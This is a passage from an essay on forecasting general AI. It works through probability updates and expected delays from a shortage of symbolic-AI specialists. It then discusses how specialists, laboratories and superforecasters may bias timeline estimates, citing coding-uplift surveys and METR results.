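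New evidence should also change the figure. For example, a result might be twice as likely if current methods are enough as if they aren't. For the person at 0.24, seeing that result doubles the odds from 24:76 to 48:76, which raises the probability to 0.39 and the forecast for 2035 from 0.34 to 0.43. A single impressive benchmark score therefore shouldn't convert a sceptic, but several independent ones should have a large effect.

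The second example concerns the shortage of specialists. Suppose that current methods fall short with probability 0.5, that the missing part is then symbolic with probability 0.4, and that a lack of specialists then holds up the work with probability 0.2 and costs ten years. The expected delay is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 years

or nearly five months. This is an average of very different cases, a 96% chance of no delay and a 4% chance of ten years. Because the shortage matters in only 4% of cases, it can lower the chance of general AI by 2035 by at most four percentage points. The disagreement about methods in the first example changed it by 34 points.

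Someone who firmly believes that expertise in symbolic AI is needed might put the same three probabilities at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which gives an expected delay of 3.6 years. The earlier estimate is small because it allows for doubt at each step.

It also matters what kind of symbolic part is missing, because specialists in solvers are easier to find than people who could build a successor to Cyc. Divide the 0.4 into a 0.3 chance that general AI needs a better solver and a 0.1 chance that it needs a new Cyc. Let a shortage hold up the solver with probability 0.05 for two years, and the new Cyc with probability 0.65 for 20 years. The average chance that a shortage matters is still 0.2, but the expected delay becomes

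0.5 × (0.3 × 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.65 × 20) = 0.67 years

or about eight months, and nearly all of it comes from the new Cyc. On these numbers, a forecaster who wants to improve the estimate should spend little time on the supply of solver designers, and much more on whether general AI will need common sense that people have written down.

### Bias among specialists and laboratories

People tend to study what they consider important, and years of work on a subject can make it seem even more important. Of those who answered the AAAI's questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. The chapter on embodied AI, which had a similar group of volunteers, includes a warning about this bias, but the chapter on reasoning does not. The reasoning chapter's chairs included Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group had argued that LLMs can't plan. Only a small share of respondents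 thought that reasoning must guarantee correct results, and in response the chairs suggested doing more to communicate the successes of formal methods.

These specialists know more than most people about what solvers can do and where LLMs fail, so their opinions deserve weight. But a specialist can overestimate both how much general AI needs their field and how far the field still has to go, and both errors make the forecast later. Most of Hanson's experts thought their own subfields had covered a tenth of the distance or less, perhaps because researchers spend their time on unsolved problems.

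Laboratories have the opposite incentive, since they raise money on the promise of their current methods. The estimates behind the uplift model show how large the effect of this incentive might be. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR, which measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in its study. Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the benefit. METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

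If every other parameter is set to Kokotajlo's median, the simple version of the model predicts the Automated Coder in 13 months with a present uplift of 4 and in 44 months with an uplift of 1.04. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also admit that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results beforehand.

Superforecasters are a partial check on both groups because most of them have no career invested in either method. Their median of 2047 is close to the experts' 2050, which suggests that professional loyalty isn't shifting the experts' date by much, unless the superforecasters relied on what experts had published. Superforecasters can still be wrong, even without a stake in the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the length of software task, measured by the time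 a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to both medians.
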